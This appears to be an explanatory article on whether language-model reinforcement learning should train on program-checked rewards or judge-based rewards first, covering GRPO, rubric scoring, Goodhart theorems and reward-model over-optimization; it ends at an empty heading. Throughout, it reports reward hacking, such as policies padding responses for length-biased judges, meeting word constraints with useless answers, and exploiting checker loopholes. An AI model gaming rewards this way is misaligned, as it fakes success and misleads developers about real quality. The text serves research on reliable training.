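# The order of verifiable and judge-based reward stages in language-model reinforcement learning

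## Verifiable rewards, judge-based rewards and training stages

Reinforcement learning is one of the last steps in turning a language model into a usable assistant or problem-solver. The model writes responses to prompts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score, called the reward, comes either from a program that checks the response against something known, such as the right answer to a sum, or from another model that judges how good the response is. Many developers use both kinds of reward, so they have to decide which to train on first, or whether to train on both at once.

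### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Two training steps come before reinforcement learning: pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. In supervised fine-tuning, the network trains on prompts paired with good responses until it answers the question and stops.

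Both steps have the model imitate text that already exists, and as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, both give every token of that text the same weight. In reinforcement learning the text comes from the model itself, and the weight depends on the reward. Researchers call the model in this role the policy: a rule π that assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximises

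average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this training began. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward more freely.

How often a model already produces rewarded responses before training matters a good deal. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning as shifting probability among responses the model can already produce. In a toy experiment, they rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, because it almost never received the reward.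 They found that partial credit for near misses can overcome this problem, but a pass-or-fail reward can only strengthen responses the model happens to sample.

### One step of GRPO, with numbers

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others in the group. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

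advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. The policy writes four responses, and only response A ends in 77. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. The mean reward is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Response A's normalized reward is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has a normalized reward of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The right-hand columns of the table show the same calculation for a different prompt, where a judge scores four responses on a scale from 1 to 10. Those scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

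| Response | Checked reward | Advantage | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.73 | 7 | +1.41 |
| B | 0 | −0.58 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | 5 | −1.41 |

The update then raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in responses with a negative one. A cap limits how much any single update can change these probabilities. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the sound reasoning in response B becomes less likely along with the mistake that spoiled it.

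If all four responses pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. This happens often. A policy that passes a given check 95% of the time will pass all four times in 81% of groups. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes a run that combined checked and judged prompts, in which the training software discarded 35 to 49% of the checked groups because their rewards were all equal, and kept every judged group.

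Groups of responses scored by a judge rarely drop out of training, because the scores nearly always differ a little. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of those differences, so scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 produce the same advantages as 7, 6, 6 and 5. If the tenth of a point was noise, GRPO trains on it as strongly as on a full-point difference. Lambert discusses a 2025 proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the division, but notes that prompts on which only a sample or two succeeds would then count for less, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

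### From checked answers to judged ones

A verifiable reward is one that a fixed check computes against something known, such as a reference answer, a test suite or a word limit. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models. *Tulu 3* took the existing set-up for learning from human preferences and replaced the scoring model with a checking function, which gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were maths problems with known answers, and the rest carried constraints on the form of the response, each with its own checker. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the method was nearly named after "ground truth" instead. That name would have fitted badly, since many different programs can pass the same test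 suite and no single one of them is the true answer.

A judge-based reward comes from a model's assessment of the response. The older kind uses a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train the reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, and it gives any response a single score. In the usual method, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The newer kind uses an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to grade or compare responses in words. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that it applies one by one.

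Many rewards used in practice fall between these definitions. It helps to distinguish the standard a response must meet from what applies that standard.

| Reward | Standard | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | A number in the prompt | A counter |
| Boxed maths answer | A reference answer | A program that extracts and matches |
| Multiple-choice answer | The correct letter | A matching program, sometimes with a model in reserve |
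| Test suite written by a model | Tests that a model composed | A computer that runs them |
| Science answer with a reference | A reference answer | An LLM judge |
| Rubric score | Weighted criteria | An LLM judge, item by item |
| Pairwise preference | Only "which is better?" | A reward model or an LLM judge |

The last column determines which term applies. A reward is verifiable if a program gives the score and judge-based if a model does. The model-written test suite is therefore verifiable and the science answer is judge-based, even though the tests may encode a model's misreading of the task and the science reference may be a settled fact. The terms depend only on what applies the standard, although judgement can also enter when someone writes it.

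Even a simple verifiable reward requires choices about how to check an answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the standard maths reward as 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference and 0 if not, where "equivalent" may allow for formatting differences. Someone has to decide whether 0.5 matches 1/2. The maths prompt usually tells the policy to box its final answer so that a short pattern-matching rule can find it, and a correct response without the box can fail. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Rubrics as Rewards* when they tested models on multiple-choice questions. Their program looked for a boxed letter, and if it found none, they passed the response to GPT-4o to identify the chosen option. A reward built this way would be verifiable for most responses and judge-based for the rest.

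Rubrics spread across more of the range than any other case. In the version Gunjal and colleagues call explicit, a judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

With their weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one, a response that meets two essential criteria but misses one important and one optional criterion earns 2.0 / 3.0, or 0.67. They also observe that RLVR is a special case of this formula, in which the rubric has a single criterion, "matches the known answer", and a program marks it. A single rubric can also hold very different kinds of criteria. One that Lambert reprints, for a request to a museum curator, requires exactly five artefacts, which a program could come close to counting, and "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which no program could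 check.

Where a judged reward sits on this range seems to matter in practice. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical prompts with GRPO and tested them on a held-out part of HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge only rated responses from 1 to 10, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on the reference answer. However, the test itself used rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. The best score also came from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, so splitting the judgement into more checkable pieces did not keep improving the results.

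Rewards based on pairwise preferences are the least verifiable, and the preferences need not come from humans. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness built on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear margin. The reward model therefore predicts which response the earlier model would prefer.

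### Verifiability and reliability

A reward can rest on a perfectly accurate check and still be a poor guide to quality. If someone asks for a summary of a report in exactly 100 words, a word counter can check the length without error, but it will also give full marks to 100 words of padding.

A reward is verifiable if a fixed check can compute it, and reliable to the extent that it ranks responses in the order its designers intend. People in the field often treat the two as the same, which does little harm on maths problems, where the right answer is most of what anyone wants. *Soft-SVeRL* calls exact-match rewards reliable and says the policy cannot directly manipulate them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, more carefully says that such rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise notes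 that being able to check an answer does not determine what to reward, or by how much.

Constraints on form give the clearest example of a model improving on a proxy reward while getting worse at the intended goal. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a sentence limit or a required word. The model's score on IFBench, their test of unfamiliar constraints, rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, which measures general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tend to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the recipe.

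Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the same trade across five model configurations. Training on constraint checkers raised the average rate of satisfied constraints from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while response quality dropped from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10. They explain the gap with Bayes' rule. For a request x and a constraint c, the probability that y is the right response is proportional to

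p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

that is, to how well y meets the constraint times how natural y is as an answer to the request alone. The checker measures the first factor and omits the second. Raising a reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and here it happened with checkers doing exactly what their programmers wrote.

The quality scores in both studies came from LLM judges, so the evidence against a perfectly verifiable reward depends on judge-based scores. Some of the failures, however, are clear without a judge. Yoon and colleagues show that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong recent model, answered a request well without the constraint they tested. When the same request required exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4."

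Judges also have faults, the best known of which is length bias, a tendency to score longer responses higher at equal quality. A judge with a small length bias may rank most responses correctly at the start of training, but it also has to be reliable on the responses the policy produces after training on the reward. One way to define reliability precisely is as the probability that the reward ranks two responses drawn from a policy π in the order the designers would choose. This probability depends on both the reward and the policy. It can be high before training and much lower afterward, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score high by mistake. For example, an error that affects one response in a thousand at the start may affect most responses by the end.

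A judge's performance on a fixed set of responses is therefore only part of what a developer needs to know. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, while a much larger judge scored 87.3. Yet training against it made the policy worse at keeping to the language the user had asked for. Two years earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had warned more generally that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a policy that has changed since. It experimented with retraining the reward model during training on fresh responses mixed with 10% of the older data.

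### Stages, mixing, forgetting and entropy

A stage is a stretch of training with one fixed set of prompts and rewards. Sequential training runs stages one after another, each starting from the policy the previous stage produced. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had two reinforcement learning stages and used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the second. A verified-first order puts stages with verifiable rewards before stages with judge-based rewards, and a judged-first order does the reverse. Mixed training uses several domains and reward types at once. These categories overlap in practice, since a late stage can itself be a mixture.

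Training in stages risks forgetting, the loss of an earlier stage's gains during a later stage. *DeepSeekMath* gives an example, though from next-token training on a small model of 1.3 billion parameters rather than from reinforcement learning. Training on code raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 12.2% to 25.0%, and training on maths afterwards returned it to 12.2%. Training on code and maths together gave 29.3%. However, the mixed model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scoring 17.6% without tools against 21.9% for the model trained on code first and maths second. It is uncertain how far these results apply to reinforcement learning. Lambert remarks that reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's general capabilities, so forgetting between its stages may well be milder.

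A stage also affects how varied the model's outputs are when the next stage begins. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely and about 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99%. When entropy is low, repeated samples are much alike, which leaves GRPO little to learn from because it learns only from differences within a group. Training can raise or lower entropy. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards over a broad range of prompts raised it and damaged the model's abilities, so more variety is not good in itself.

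Supporters of the verified-first view argue that developers should train on the most reliable rewards first and judged rewards last, because policies learn to exploit judges. They generally take this to mean training on checkable maths, code and constraints before helpfulness and style.

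## The theoretical argument for ordering stages by reward reliability

The case for leaving judged rewards until last depends more on the kind of errors in a reward than on their number. Random errors average out over many samples, so training still moves the policy in the right direction, but the policy can learn to exploit an error that is the same every time.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a checker fails correct answers at rate n and passes wrong ones at rate f. For a policy with accuracy p, the expected reward is

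(1 − n)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − n − f)p

With n = 0.10 and f = 0.05, the expected reward is 0.05 + 0.85p. A policy that is right 40% of the time averages 0.39, and one that is right 60% of the time averages 0.56, so the more accurate policy still gets a higher reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant 0.05 drops out, and the errors only narrow the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.85. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them by subtracting 0.05 from every reward and dividing the result by 0.85, which brings the expected reward back to p. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) builds on this idea.

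Suppose a judge scores quality out of 10 but adds 0.3 points for every 100 words. A response of quality 8.0 at 200 words scores 8.6, while a response of quality 7.8 at 300 words scores 8.7. Training favours the worse response whenever it compares the two, and drawing more samples does not correct the error. Adding 100 words raises the score whenever it lowers quality by less than 0.3 points. A judge with no length bias, but whose scores vary at random by about a point, would rank this pair wrongly about 44% of the time, yet on average it would still push the policy towards the better response.

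*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the general form of the biased judge:

reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature

Here the spurious feature is length. Training raises whichever part is easier to raise.

For random error there is a fairly complete theory. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each prompt as a choice among a few ways of answering, some right and some wrong, and work out how GRPO shifts probability between them. In the simplest version, with one right way and one wrong way, accuracy changes at the rate

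η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J = 1 − n − f. The sign of J settles the direction. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%; if it is zero, accuracy drifts; and if it is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. The size of J affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues reckon that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, and by the same rule the checker above, with J = 0.85, would need about 18% more.

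Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that in real training random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty constrains the policy. The losses can still be small. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score on unit tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 as both error rates rose from 5% to 30%, though each figure comes from a single run.

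All of this assumes that the checker's errors do not depend on features the policy can learn. Suppose the checker's only false positives come from accepting any response that contains a certain word, and 5% of wrong answers contain it at first. Then f starts at 0.05, as before. Once the policy learns to write the word every time, every answer passes, right or wrong. Now f is 1 and both n and J are 0, so right answers receive no more reward than wrong ones. When Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in an arithmetic checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, training stalled or collapsed, whereas random errors mostly slowed it down.

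A checker with an error like that is no safer than a biased judge. Gupta and Joshi conclude that moving from rules to judges replaces a benign error with a dangerous one only when the policy can trigger the judge's mistaken approvals.

### The argument in four premises

Getting from biased judges to a rule about order takes four premises:

1. Judged rewards err systematically.
2. The harm grows as a policy trains on them for longer.
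3. Skills from a verified stage survive a short judged stage afterwards.
4. Later training does not repair the damage from an early judged stage.

If all four conditions hold, a developer should first train skills with verifiable rewards, then add a brief judge-based stage for the qualities no program can check, and stop before the policy has learned to exploit many of the judge's faults.

There is good evidence that judges make systematic errors, such as length bias. Adding more judges helps less than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

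Checkers also have correlated errors. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight responses to each of 24,998 maths prompts from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group. At that level, eight responses amount to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may only reflect how hard each prompt is, as Xin acknowledges. Many of the errors are also wrong rejections, such as a correct fraction in an unexpected format, which the policy can avoid by changing the format without losing accuracy. The two kinds of reward therefore differ in how exploitable their errors tend to be, though there will be exceptions on both sides.

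### When more training on a flawed reward does harm

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives conditions under which the harm from verifier errors grows. It considers a fixed pass-or-fail reward that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Suppose the reward accepts 60% of a policy's responses and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all responses are correct. If it accepts 70% after more training but 30% of those are wrong, the average reward has risen while the share of correct responses has fallen to 49%.

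They prove that the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows when the sum of two terms is positive. The first term measures how strongly the wrong responses already being accepted reinforce themselves. It is never negative and, other things being equal, it increases with their share, which creates a feedback loop. The second measures whether learning to tell correct responses from rejected ones also favours the wrong responses that pass. If this term is negative enough, the wrong share shrinks, so harm need not grow. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which leaky unit tests inflated the reward, but the amount of wrong code that passed did not increase over 800 steps.

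Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, because its prompts, responses and rewards would look exactly the same if every accepted response were correct. Their analysis is about automatic checks, but this proof doesn't depend on what computes the verdict, so it should apply equally to a judge that passes or fails responses. A developer therefore needs some outside measure of quality to know when to stop a judged stage before it does harm.

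A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Whether this protects against errors in the reward depends on how often those errors are very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as they do under a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

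They prove that when the reward error has heavy tails, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that one response in a million has an error above 100. A policy that produces such responses one time in a hundred gains at least a point of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand gains as much with a KL divergence of about 0.013. The divergence needed for the same gain therefore falls as the errors get more extreme. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same two policies would have KL divergences of about 50 and 500.

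If the reward error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that would fool one of the models. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by a few hundredths of a point and added 13 units of KL divergence.

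This doesn't settle the matter, because independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which a reward is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but noisy about middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and selecting ever harder for reward brings average quality back to where it began. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues (2023) saw quality rise and then fall during training on a reward model. A biased judge fits this case better than the heavy-tailed one. A score out of 10 cannot take extreme values, and GRPO also limits the influence of any single score, since no normalized reward in a group of four can exceed 1.73. But neither limit removes a bias such as a small bonus for every extra 100 words.

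El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where further optimization is useless from cases where it is harmful, and prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that quality and error are independent, and find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. This seems to conflict with the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, unless the two results use different measures of failure.

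None of these theorems is about the order of stages. They support limiting how long a model trains against a judge, wherever that stage comes in the sequence. Any reason to put the judge-based stage last has to come from how one stage affects another.

### Order at the optimum

In an idealised setting, order either makes no difference or makes all the difference, depending on a technical choice. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a proof of a standard result: the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence is

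reference policy × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1

Suppose the verified reward multiplies the odds of response A over response B by 7, and the judged reward multiplies them by 3. If each stage uses the previous stage's result as its reference policy, the final odds are 21 times the original model's in either order. If both stages use the original model as the reference, the last stage reaches its own optimum regardless of what came before, so the final odds are 3 times the original model's if the judged stage comes last and 7 times if the verified stage does.

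Real training does not reach these optima because it stops early and learns from a limited number of samples. The stages also usually have different prompts, so the outcome depends on how changes on one set of prompts carry over to another. Arguments about order therefore concern these departures from the ideal. Still, the calculation shows that the choice of reference policy deserves more attention than it usually gets in this debate.

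If the last stage has the strongest effect on the policy, the most reliable reward belongs last, which suggests an argument for running the judged stage first. Ending with a judged stage makes the judge's preferences, including its faults, the final influence on every response. Anyone who defends running the verifiable stage first has to deny that the most recent training has the strongest effect, or argue that a judged stage can be short enough to have little effect.

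But the most reliable reward may not be a verifiable one. Training last on constraint checkers, like those Yoon and colleagues studied, could also make the policy's responses worse.

### Whether verified skills survive a judged stage

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theorem about when training on one task helps or harms another. It treats the policy as choosing among strategies for answering. When the KL penalty is very weak, training leaves only the strategies that the training prompts favoured most, and keeps their relative probabilities as they were. On a new prompt, the probability of a valid strategy becomes

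probability of strategies both favoured and valid / probability of all favoured strategies

with both probabilities taken from the policy before training.

Suppose that after a verified stage, a policy answers a maths problem with careful working 40% of the time, a fluent sketch 20% of the time, and something else otherwise, and that only careful working succeeds. In the limit, a judged stage that favours both careful working and fluent sketches raises the success rate to 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%, while one that favours only fluent sketches lowers it to zero. Whether the policy keeps using careful working therefore depends on what the judge rewards, and a short judged stage helps mainly because it stops well before this limit.

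Experiments give the premise moderate support. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained on one environment after another mostly kept their earlier skills. They forgot more in two environments that shared little with the others, and the order of training affected their performance in unfamiliar environments.

The best theoretical support for the verified-first order may come from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the harm a reward error does depends on the policy training starts from. In the paper's simplified model, an error on responses the policy hardly ever produces has almost no effect on the outcome. For example, a judge that overrates confident but wrong proofs does little damage if a verified stage has already made wrong proofs rare, but if the judged stage comes first, wrong proofs are still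 common and training reinforces them.

The theorem guarantees this protection only when the error's starting probability is very low. The required probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the condition is easier to meet when the judged stage is short. The protection also covers only errors that the verified stage has made rare. Training on maths answers does not make padding rare, because a padded solution with the right answer earns full reward.

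### Whether early damage lasts

The same fact about padding supports the claim that later training does not repair early damage. If a judged stage teaches the policy to pad, and a verified stage then rewards only correct answers, padded and concise correct solutions earn the same reward. In the theorem from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the policy keeps its existing preference between two strategies that both succeed, so the verified stage leaves the padding habit unchanged.

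An experiment by Egashira and colleagues comes close to showing this, although it alternated between rewards rather than running them in stages. They trained mostly on a flawed checker and switched to a perfect one every tenth step. In the milder cases this largely restored accuracy, but the models kept the habit that triggered the flawed checker's errors and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. In the worst cases, accuracy still collapsed unless they used the perfect checker every second step.

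A judged stage can also make a useful approach so rare that a later verified stage with pass-or-fail rewards may never find it again. Shang and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that give partial credit. If mediocre responses start out more likely than the best ones, they can gain probability and stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. An early stage that trains the policy to give mostly fluent but mediocre answers would create these conditions.

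The main problem with this premise is that it also applies to late damage. If padding survives a verified stage that follows it, padding learned in a final judged stage survives too, since no later training can remove it. Permanence alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either order. The verified-first view needs the stronger claim that early damage also harms later learning, as with the approach that becomes too rare to find. That can happen, but a long verified stage can also make a good way of writing so rare that the policy never produces it for the judge to reward.

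Assuming a short judged stage may also weaken the case for putting the verified stage first, because a judged stage short enough to preserve maths skills may do little harm at the start. The case is strongest if the policy picks up good style quickly and the judge's faults slowly, which none of the theorems above implies.

### More capable policies and weaker judges

Training on verifiable rewards is supposed to make the policy more capable, and a more capable policy may be better at exploiting a judge. The classic evidence predates current methods. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and an Atari game) using nine deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the size of the agents' networks and, in some settings, how long the agents trained or how precise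 their actions and observations were.

For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. For the other four rewards, greater capability did not reduce performance on the true objective. In one traffic simulation, the intended goal was short commutes but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly from a slip road, while larger ones learned to stop the merging cars altogether, which kept traffic on the main road fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stranded.

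These agents were not language models, and making a network larger is not the same as putting it through an extra stage of training. Later work on language models provides similar but inconclusive evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model graded answers without a reference, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. They also report that exploiting a checker's loopholes became more common with longer reinforcement learning, and that a policy too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it. But in one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after training on examples of it, while some Qwen models of similar size adopted it, so a policy's habits seem to matter as well as its strength.

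If the worry is right, a verified-first order has a drawback, because the judge is used when the policy's responses are hardest to judge. This would offset some of the benefit that Shang and colleagues' theorem suggests. Verified training makes some of the judge's errors irrelevant by making the responses that trigger them rare, but it may also enable the policy to produce responses that trigger other errors. Which effect is larger probably depends on the judge.

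### Other grounds for choosing an order

Stages can be ordered by criteria other than reliability, and developers who choose the same order may have different reasons. *Omni-Thinker* (2025), which trains on checked and judged tasks in one system, orders tasks by forgetting, starting with the skills that later training harms least and ending with those it harms most. Either kind of reward could come last, depending on how much forgetting is measured for each task.

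Arguments from entropy can support either order. In the model of Rad and colleagues, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct approach was most likely at the start, and the other correct approaches disappear. After a long verified stage, the policy's samples could then be too alike for a judge to compare, which favors putting the judged stage earlier or keeping the verified one short. But Clay and colleagues hypothesize that models with lower entropy after several rounds of fine-tuning are more resistant to random rewards. If so, low entropy would be an advantage when training moves to the noisier reward.

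A judge biased towards length trains the model to write longer responses, which are more likely to hit the token limit in the next stage. Gupta and Joshi note that penalising these truncated responses adds noise to the reward, since some of them were on course to be correct. That favours putting the judged stage later. But training on hard problems can also lengthen responses, and a developer might want to finish with a stage that rewards brevity.

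The last of these grounds is the idea that general skills should come before specialized ones, as they do in most education. This tends to favour putting judged rewards first, because they usually cover the broadest range of prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some support, reporting that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths with a checker. Training with a checker gave only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whichever prompts were used. An early judged stage might therefore also improve checkable skills before their own stage begins, although those experiments used short training runs on models that did not reason at length before answering.

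## Experiments in which models exploit their judges

An experiment on judge exploitation needs two scores for each response, the one the policy trains on and another that represents the quality its designers want. Both scores usually rise early in training. If the training score keeps rising while the other levels off or falls, the policy is exploiting the judge. For the second score, a token count or a known answer reliably measures a narrow property such as length or correctness, but to measure overall quality researchers nearly always use another judge, which may share the first one's faults.

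### Over-optimization of reward models

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI tested how far a policy can train on a reward model before quality suffers (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Human ratings at every point would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The policy trained only on a proxy's scores, and the gold model scored the same responses to measure their quality.

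The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, measures how far training has moved the policy, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient α sets how steeply the gold score climbs, and β sets how quickly the gain diminishes. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy generates n responses and the reward model picks one. For this method, the formula is d × (α − β × d). They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment up to n = 60,000.

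The reinforcement learning formula implies that the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and that a policy at x times that distance has x × (1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever the values of α and β. The policy has 85% of the peak gain at half the distance, 61% at twice the distance, and none at 2.7 times the distance. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses much less of the gain than running for twice as many. This is probably the best quantitative support for keeping a judged stage short. However, the formula is unreliable very close to the starting point, so it is of little use for extremely short stages.

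Policies could train longer against larger proxies before the gold score began to fall. α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew, which makes the peak later and higher. For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at a gain of 0.68, when the KL divergence is about 7. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to a gain of 0.90 at a KL divergence of about 20.

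Two other results bear on stage order. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is evidence against the worry that more capable policies exploit judges faster, at least when the extra capability comes from size. A KL penalty also protected no better than early stopping, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

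The main weakness of the design is the gold model. It shares its architecture with the proxies, and the experiment treats its scores as correct even where they are faulty. If the gold model favours long responses, a proxy that learns to favour them too looks accurate. The experiment measures a proxy's error only against the gold model, not against human judgement, so over-optimization of a real reward model could set in earlier than these curves suggest.

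Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences were the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the general pattern.

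Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

square root of the smaller of: log(number of comparisons), KL divergence

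In this simple form, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Moving the policy further than the data can support brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. More preference data therefore allows a somewhat longer judged stage, with quickly diminishing returns. But Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing samples. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so developers can't use this rule directly to decide when to stop training.

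Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh responses as the policy changes. Splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β × d × log k to the final gold score, according to Gao and colleagues' formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed over-optimization, but each round brought a smaller improvement than the one before.

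### The same design with LLM judges and rubrics

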